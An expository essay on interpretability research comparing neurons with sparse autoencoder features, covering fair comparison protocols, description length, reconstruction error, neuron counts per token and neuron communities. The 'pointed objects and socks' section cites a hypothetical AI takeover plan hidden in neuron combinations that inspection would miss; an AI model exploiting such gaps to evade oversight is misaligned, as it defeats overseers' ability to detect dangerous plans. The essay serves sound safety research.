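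The checks also found two weaknesses. Changing the mixture of code around the concepts moved the profiles by a median of 2.3 noise units, more than redrawing the texts did. For eight kinds of statement, the surrounding code differed between sets A and B by more than the design allowed.

This is one study of one model and one programming language. The method needs a list of concepts in advance, and because it goes from concepts to neurons, it doesn't show whether a neuron has only one meaning. Wilam doesn't favor either neurons or learned features. But the formula doesn't require neurons, so a researcher could compute the same profile for SAE features from the same prompts and compare the two in the same units.

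### What to match

At least seven things can tilt a comparison between two sets of units:

| What to match | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Number of units | A larger set contains more good matches by luck |
| Units active per token | A set that uses more units can rebuild activations better |
| Reconstruction loss | A set can look tidy by leaving out whatever is hard to name |
| Length of descriptions | Longer labels can cover more exceptions |
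| Explainer model | A better explainer raises the scores of the units it describes |
| Corpus | Units can seem to have one meaning in a narrow set of texts |
| Range of activation strengths | Units can look cleaner when only strong firings count |

The comparison by Templeton and colleagues shows how hard it is to meet every condition in the table. Claude 3 Opus described 100 random SAE features and 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet and predicted their activations on new text. The features were significantly more interpretable than the neurons on average. Using the same explainer for both was fair, but the features came from the residual stream and the neurons from the preceding MLP layer, and the dictionaries had up to 34 million features to divide the meanings among.

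A larger set of units is more likely to match a concept by luck. If each random unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching, a set of 128 has a 12% chance of containing a match, and a set of 4,096 has a 98% chance. More units can also bring real gains. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated their search for two-word phrases in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons. Its neurons' strongest examples contained the right phrase 20% of the time, compared with almost never in ordinary models.

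The same search shows that a test can be too easy. The neurons selected in ordinary models still had an average AUC of 0.988 for detecting the phrases, meaning they ranked a text with the phrase above one without it 98.8% of the time on average.

Shabalin and Piotrowski controlled for more differences between the sets than Templeton and colleagues did. They compared neurons with transcoder features for the same MLP layers, split each neuron by sign, and kept only the strongest activations on each token so that both sets used the same number of units. When a judge had to tell different units' examples apart, neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on examples from the whole activation range. A researcher could report either result as the answer to whether neurons are as interpretable as learned features.

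The results for reconstruction were similarly mixed. In Gemma 3 4B, the strongest neurons alone rebuilt the layer's output worse than always guessing the average. With a linear map trained to correct this output, the neurons changed the model's predictions less than transcoders with the same number of active units did, but their reconstruction was still worse. No comparison can equalise everything at once, so it is better to report both measures over a range of budgets than at a single one.

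Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee the right units either. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43%. The artificial features were independent, unlike real ones, but the example still shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well with the wrong entries.

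Lamsiyah and colleagues add that researchers should insert the reconstructions into the model in the same way and record how they scaled the dictionary. Doubling the length of every column halves every entry in the code, so a fixed threshold then selects different firings. They also report that the advantage of some SAE classifiers shrank when researchers gave the ordinary activations an equally sophisticated classifier, so a fair comparison should also match the effort spent on each side.

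### Bits as a common currency

Description length puts several of these quantities on one scale. Earlier it served to compare names for a unit that either fires or doesn't. For graded activations, if the prediction errors are roughly normally distributed,

total bits = bits for the label + (n/2) × log₂(v) + constant

Here n is the number of tokens and v is the average squared error that remains when a judge uses the label. The constant depends on how precisely we record the activations and is the same for every label.

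Take the weekday unit again, and suppose that context adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1. For comparison, take a second unit that is 1 on Monday and 0 on other days, with the same variation. If the judge gets the scale right, the remaining errors v are:

| Label | Cosine unit | Monday-only unit |
|---|---|---|
| "Monday" | 0.343 | 0.010 |
| "Closeness to Monday in the week" | 0.010 | 0.092 |

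At 15 bits per word, the shorter label takes 15 bits and the longer one takes 90. For the cosine unit, the longer label saves about 2.55 bits per weekday token, so it makes up for its extra 75 bits by the 30th token. For the Monday-only unit, the shorter label is better from the start. The same formula therefore favors the graded label for one unit and the category for the other, without anyone deciding in advance which kind is better. The result still depends on the vocabulary, as Goodman's example of "grue" showed, so researchers should fix the vocabulary before they see the units.

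The total description length for a set of units includes the dictionary and its labels, the code for each token, and the remaining error. Identifying k active units out of m takes roughly k × log₂(m) bits, plus the bits for their strengths. Identifying 50 active units takes 900 bits for a transcoder with 262,144 features and about 716 for the 20,480 neuron poles of a layer in Gemma 3 4B. Two sets with the same number of active units can therefore have different description lengths.

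Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, compare SAEs by description length. They warn that an objective based only on reconstruction and sparsity favours extremely wide dictionaries. For images of handwritten digits, a dictionary of memorised digits needs very few features per image but a huge number in total, while a dictionary of tiny fragments needs many features per image. Features for whole line segments gave the shortest description.

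Descriptions written in sentences can also be measured in bits. A natural language autoencoder's 500-token description would take up to 7,500 bits at 15 bits per token, although predictable text compresses to much less. A researcher could compare that with the number of bits in an SAE's code and include the error that each leaves.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) applies ideas from the philosophy of science to interpretability. It claims that replacing sparsity with description length avoids unwanted feature splitting, gives a principled choice of dictionary size and makes the explanation unique. The explanation can be unique only for a given way of counting bits. The paper leaves open how to ensure that the features are causally relevant to the model's behaviour, since a short description of the activations could rely on features that the model never uses.

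### Benchmarks with a list of concepts

Many benchmarks avoid the problem of judging labels by starting with concepts that people have chosen. A set of units scores well if it contains a good match for each concept. Colin and colleagues criticise an early example, Network Dissection, because it can recognise only the concepts in its own vocabulary and equates interpretability with matching them.

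Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, use GPT-2 Small and the same kind of sentence as Cunningham and colleagues, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They describe each sentence by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which comes first. For each value of an attribute, they build a direction

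u = (average activation on sentences with that value) − (average activation on all sentences)

To change "Mary" to "Anna", the researchers subtract Mary's direction and add Anna's. Such edits usually agreed with the intended change more than 80% of the time, which gave the researchers a standard for judging SAEs.

The SAEs trained on sentences of this kind needed to change more features and still gave less control, and those trained on ordinary text often needed to change 32 or more. Fixing the columns at random made the task-specific SAEs much worse. This differs from some of Korznikov and colleagues' results, perhaps because Makelov and colleagues allowed only two, four or six changes for these SAEs. With so few changes, it is harder to compensate for bad directions by combining many of them.

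Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark may overlook useful dictionaries that don't align with a "human-chosen ontology". To reduce this risk, they use a main editing test that doesn't depend on what the features mean and allows different features to be edited in each sentence. When naming features, they also accept combinations, such as "the other name is one of these ten and comes first". But their chosen list of attributes still determines which edits count as a success. They also describe SAEs as splitting two-valued attributes into too many features, a judgment that depends partly on having started with two values.

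The bias is more explicit in Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, a study of vision models. They compare SAE features with human annotations of photographs, such as the colours and patterns on a bird, and score each match by

F₁ = 2 × specificity × sensitivity / (specificity + sensitivity)

Before scoring, they turn every activation above zero into 1 and the rest into 0. They do this deliberately, because they consider a feature insufficiently disentangled if its strength encodes several concepts. Our weekday unit would get an F₁ of 0.5 for "Monday", since its specificity is one third and its sensitivity is 1. The label "closeness to Monday" couldn't be scored at all.

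Klotz and colleagues let up to three features represent a concept, but combine them with "or". For overlapping units along a curve, a particular value often corresponds to two neighbours being active at once, so representing it requires "and".

The benchmark is carefully designed, within the limits of its list. The researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, so that large dictionaries don't score higher by chance. They also edit photographs to change a single attribute and check whether the matched features respond. For the bird images, SAEs with better matches generally responded better. For more complex scenes, this relationship largely disappeared, and several types of SAE responded worse when their dictionaries became very large. A feature that matched a concept on the list therefore did not necessarily track it.

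A benchmark like this is useful to someone who needs those particular concepts. To compare ontologies, it would need lists of concepts from people with different expectations, covering both quantities, such as the number of characters in a line, and categories, such as "Arabic script".

### A protocol

A comparison that took all this into account might go as follows:

1. Choose the model, the layer and two different corpora before looking at any units, and record how you sampled the texts. Wilam does most of this, but with one corpus.
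2. Split neurons by sign and give every set of units the same budgets, for example 10, 50 and 200 active per token. Report the number of units, the reconstruction error and the change in the model's predictions at each budget. Shabalin and Piotrowski come closest for neurons and transcoders.
3. Draw units at random, once with equal chances and once in proportion to how often they fire. Templeton and colleagues drew neurons and features at random. The second sample matters because a small part of a dictionary can account for most of its activity.
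4. Give one explainer the same number of examples from the same ranges of activation, with the same limit on words. Allow it to name a category, a quantity or an effect on the output.
5. Test the labels on new texts from both corpora, for whether each unit fires and how strongly. Convert the results to bits and add the cost of the labels.
6. Repeat the procedure on a model with random weights, and on random directions or a partly random dictionary. Heap and colleagues did the first of these for SAEs and Korznikov and colleagues the last, while Tigges and colleagues used random directions as a baseline for neurons.
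7. Redraw the texts and retrain the dictionaries from new random seeds, then treat the variation as noise. Wilam redraws the texts, and Korznikov and colleagues use three seeds for most tests but only one for their naming scores.
8. Change the units and compare the effect with what the labels predict, and with a random change of the same size. Wilam compares removals with random sets of neurons, and Makelov and colleagues test edits against known attributes.

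None of these studies carries out the fourth and fifth steps in full for neurons, SAE features and curves together. Those steps bear most directly on whether meaning in a model comes in categories or degrees, because they apply both kinds of label to the same unit using the same explainer. Adding them to an existing comparison would take fairly little work, since they need a different instruction to the explainer and a different score, but no new dictionary.

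## How much of the model's behaviour the named parts account for

Even if a set of units passed every step of that protocol and most of them had accurate names, someone who had read all the names might still be unable to explain most of what the model does. The units might leave out part of the activations. Each prediction might depend on more units than anyone could read about. And a reader might not be able to tell from the names what happens when several units are active together.

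### What an SAE fails to rebuild

An SAE's reconstruction x̂ differs from the activation x by an error, x − x̂, which has no label. Researchers often report the share of variance that the reconstruction explains, such as the 0.85 that Korznikov and colleagues measured on Gemma 2 2B. The blog post *sae reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* treats the distance between x and x̂ as only a proxy for the real goal, which is that the model's predictions stay about the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Errors of the same size can affect those predictions very differently, depending on how much later layers use the direction of the error.

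A common way to report the effect on predictions is

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with the SAE − original loss) / (loss with the activation removed − original loss)

The percentage of loss recovered usually makes an SAE sound better than it is, because the denominator is the increase in loss from removing the activation altogether, which is very large. For example, inserting one early SAE raised GPT-2 Small's loss from about 3.3 to nearly 3.6. Guessing evenly among the model's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. If removing the activation raised the loss to that level, the SAE would be credited with recovering 96% of the loss.

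In 2024, Bushnaq converted such losses into training compute by asking how much compute it would take to train a model only as good as the one with the SAE inserted. Loss falls slowly as compute grows. If it falls by 11% with every tenfold increase, roughly the rate in early studies of language models, then a rise from 3.3 to 3.6 makes GPT-2 Small only as good as a model trained with about 18% of its compute, so the SAE looks much worse by this measure.

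The best result Bushnaq knew of came from an SAE with 16 million features. When its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's own activations, the model performed about as well as one trained with 10% of the compute. He guessed that the figure for most SAEs was between 1% and 10%, or even lower. These figures are for one SAE at one layer, and tracing a circuit requires several SAEs. Others replied that fitting the right scaling curve is difficult and that an SAE could be useful despite a large loss.

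Bushnaq's figures are now mainly of historical interest. By 2025, researchers had reduced the damage by briefly fine-tuning SAEs to preserve the model's predictions, or by adjusting the language model to work better with its SAE. The second method slightly changes the model the researcher wanted to explain. We can't tell from the 0.85 variance explained how far SAEs have improved on Bushnaq's measure, because variance explained can't be converted into compute without also measuring the loss.

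The error is also partly predictable. In 2024, Engels, who led the study of weekday circles, and other colleagues found that a linear map could predict about half of the error vector from the activation. Larger SAEs mostly struggled with the same contexts as smaller ones. Some of the error may therefore consist of features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet, but the part that the linear map couldn't predict may be something else. The researchers called the unexplained part of the activations "dark matter". Chris Olah of Anthropic has used the same phrase for a broader worry, quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, that a large fraction of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable".

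An explanation could have a large gap even if loss rises only slightly. Most next tokens are fairly easy to predict, so a strong model that had lost most of its circuits might still do well on average. The missing circuits could be the ones that matter in the rare situations a safety researcher cares about.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

Neurons have no reconstruction error, because they are the numbers the model computes. But keeping all of them simplifies nothing, so it matters how many a researcher can leave out. Tigges and colleagues kept about 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts of one model, and its loss rose by 2.9%. If loss falls by 11% per tenfold increase in compute, as above, that rise is equivalent to training with a little over 40% less compute, so it isn't negligible.

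*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) extended this test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. In each layer of each model, the researchers kept the most strongly activated neurons and set the rest to zero. They looked for the smallest share of neurons they could keep without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

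In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token still rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
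| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The falling share helps the defenders of neurons because it fits Cammarata's claim that larger models have narrower neurons. A neuron with a narrow job should be idle on most text. Their critics can point to the rising number. Even with perfect labels, a person reading one per second would need almost four hours to read those behind a single token in the smallest Gemma 3 model, and more than three days in the largest.

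However, these counts are the neurons needed to preserve the whole prediction on ordinary text, including grammar and style. Explaining a narrower behaviour takes fewer. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to account for subject-verb agreement in an 8-billion-parameter model. The twentyfold rise is therefore a bigger problem for anyone who wants to explain each token completely than for someone studying one behaviour.

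inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in the model that Goodfire tested. That model has a shared expert, a block of neurons that it uses on every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left this block untouched. If you count it, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together brings the share down to 12% for the same loss. That is still sparser than any Gemma 3 model, but less so than the original figure suggests.

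A mixture-of-experts model has a router that decides which tokens each expert receives. In two such models, expert neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens the router sent them, but they looked almost as selective when the researchers grouped the same tokens with k-means instead. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models may therefore come from grouping the tokens first. The researchers haven't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

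This study is a blog post that hasn't been peer reviewed, like most of the work it responds to. It doesn't test any labels. The group says it will test the 90% claim next.

### Pointed objects and socks

Hindustan Times reports that Nanda's main worry is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does, but will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a takeover plan involves neurons for pointed objects and socks, and researchers are missing how those neurons combine.

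A later neuron can easily respond to a combination. Suppose P is 1 when the text is about pointed objects and S is 1 when it is about socks, and both are otherwise 0. A later neuron computes

max(0, P + S − 1.5)

A neuron can output 0.5 when two earlier neurons are both active and nothing when only one is. A researcher who activated the earlier neurons one at a time would never see the later one respond. Testing every combination isn't feasible, because the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B form about 98 billion pairs and about 14 quadrillion groups of three.

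*I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's reply that explanations constrain one another, as the answers in a crossword do. Understanding one neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, so he thinks a whole network may be easier to understand than only the parts we care about most. He also expects a label like "deception" to be too coarse, because the parts that contribute to deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that researchers will have to look for.

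This is a good answer to the simple version of Nanda's example. The later neuron is also on the list, and a researcher who studies it will find that it activates only when both pointed objects and socks are present. The weights show which neurons could feed into it, so nobody has to search 98 billion pairs.

Checking labels against one another works less well if no single later neuron detects the combination. The joint effect could consist of small changes to thousands of neurons, each of which has a more important function. The labels for those functions could all be accurate and consistent, so the check would find no contradictions and would not reveal a mechanism that nobody has thought to label.

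Researchers could measure how tightly explanations constrain one another by hiding the labels of some neurons and asking a judge to predict them from the weights and the labels of neighbouring neurons. If Cammarata is right, the predictions should improve as more neurons are labelled.

*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) describes a method that breaks MLP activations into sparse combinations of neurons that are active together and links each combination to the inputs that activate it. In tests on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these combinations steered the models better than SAE features or a difference between average activations did. Some groups of neurons recurred in several related features. These results support Nanda's premise that combinations carry information that single labels don't show, but they also suggest that researchers can find and name at least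 some of those combinations.

### Six neurons after "an"

The best causal evidence about groups of neurons comes from *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026). Shilov and colleagues, most of whom work at Goodfire, looked for groups of neurons that matter together across 10 million prompts, then asked what the groups do. Most studies of circuits instead start with a behaviour that a researcher has chosen.

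They used Llama-3.1-8B and estimated each neuron's influence on the model's top prediction at the end of a prompt as

influence = |a × (slope of the top token's log probability with respect to a)|

where a is the neuron's activation. They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer, then linked pairs that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. An algorithm for finding clusters in networks divided the linked neurons into "communities", and the researchers kept those with at most 128 members.

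To test a community, they removed it and measured how far the prediction moved. Then they did the reverse, keeping the community and removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers. In both cases, they also kept a few "always on" neurons, which are influential on more than 20% of prompts. They measured the change by the KL divergence

D = sum over tokens t of p(t) × ln(p(t)/q(t))

where p is the model's normal prediction and q is the prediction after the change. If the model was certain of its next token, a divergence of 0.053 means that the token's probability fell to about 95%, while 4.99 means that it fell below 1%.

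One community has six neurons in six different layers, and it makes words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". For the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the model's first choice is normally "essential". Without the six neurons, it is "crucial". These are the results on 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", which the researchers picked without checking whether the community mattered for them:

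| MLP neurons removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| All except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six neurons and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers accounted for nearly all of those layers' contribution to this prediction. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. The attention layers and the MLP neurons in the other 26 layers were still working, so the result doesn't mean that ten neurons can produce the whole prediction.

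Removing any one of the six neurons hardly mattered. The average divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07, even when the neuron removed was the one that worked best alone. Removing the two strongest raised it to 0.65, and removing a third as well raised it to 2.20. A researcher who removed neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them was important for choosing a word after "an". This is a harmless example of Nanda's problem, in which a group has a clear function that testing its members individually doesn't reveal. A community that copies names from earlier in the prompt lacks this redundancy, and removing a single neuron from it raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

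Shilov and colleagues found thousands of communities of neurons, and on 10.3% of new prompts at least one community passed their tests. In a smaller run, shuffling neurons between communities as a control reduced this share from 9.9% to 2.9%, so it matters which neurons are grouped together. But a prompt counts towards the 10.3% even if a community accounts for the contribution of only one layer. If a community has to account for at least 12 layers at once, the share is 3.3%.

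The behaviours are also fairly simple, and none comes close to planning. A language model sorted the communities into types, and 42% of them complete common phrases such as "each other". Another 20% suppress a particular word that the studied model would otherwise overuse. Only about 4% perform retrieval or computation, such as recalling facts or doing arithmetic.

Small groups of neurons may still account for the model's behaviour on the other 90% of prompts. The method analyses only the last token of the prompt and puts each neuron in just one community at a time, although a neuron may belong to several. It also finds common behaviours more easily than rare ones. When the researchers tested their influence measure on addition, its top 40 neurons included only 17 of the 28 that an earlier study had identified.

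In their smaller run, choosing neurons by influence covered 9.9% of prompts, while choosing them by strength of activation covered only 2.7%. This matters for the Gemma 3 counts too, because inneratom-ai and Tigges and colleagues both ranked neurons by strength of activation. A better ranking might meet the same loss budget with far fewer neurons, although nobody has shown that it would remove the upward trend.

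### Whether the parts are useful

Researchers can also judge how much the named parts explain by using them for a task and comparing the results with those of simpler methods. SAEs did badly in two well-known tests of this kind in 2025.

The first was AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and others for detecting concepts in text and steering models towards them. Prompting was the best way to steer the models, and SAEs did worse than much simpler methods at both tasks. The comparison with prompting is a little unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions, but that doesn't explain why SAEs did worse than other methods that also change activations.

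The second came from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which tried to detect harmful requests. Linear probes on the model's ordinary activations did better than probes on SAE features, including on kinds of request that weren't in the training data. The team then made SAE research a lower priority. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, which summarises the field, also reports that attempts to use SAE features for practical jobs such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods.

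One critic of the DeepMind experiment argued that it tested something broader than SAEs, namely whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. There was little reason to expect this, so even a perfect list of features might have lost to the probe. I find this convincing as a defence of SAEs' accuracy but not of their usefulness, since the probe is still the better choice for detecting harmful requests.

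SAE research continued after these results. The post *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, January 2026) announced a collaboration with Google DeepMind that included Gemma Scope 2, a new set of SAEs and related tools for Google DeepMind's models. Anthropic's lab notes from May 2026 report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. If so, some earlier failures may have come from choosing features by the texts that activate them, since those features may not have the right effect on the output.

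Early results for neurons are more encouraging, though there is less evidence. The second part of Shone and Dunlap's study covers detection, steering and auditing. Neurons matched trained methods at steering, and they have a practical advantage over SAEs because they need no extra training. But steering needs only one or a few units with the right effect, while an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model needs a set of units that covers whatever the problem is. Success at steering is therefore weak evidence that the set is complete.

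Researchers can test every neuron in a model one at a time, at least on one question. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each neuron in Qwen3-8B up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. A sweep like this could find a neuron that changes the model's stated identity even if nobody had labelled that neuron. It would miss changes that require two neurons at once. Switching neurons off one at a time would also miss any that can stand in for one another, as after "an".
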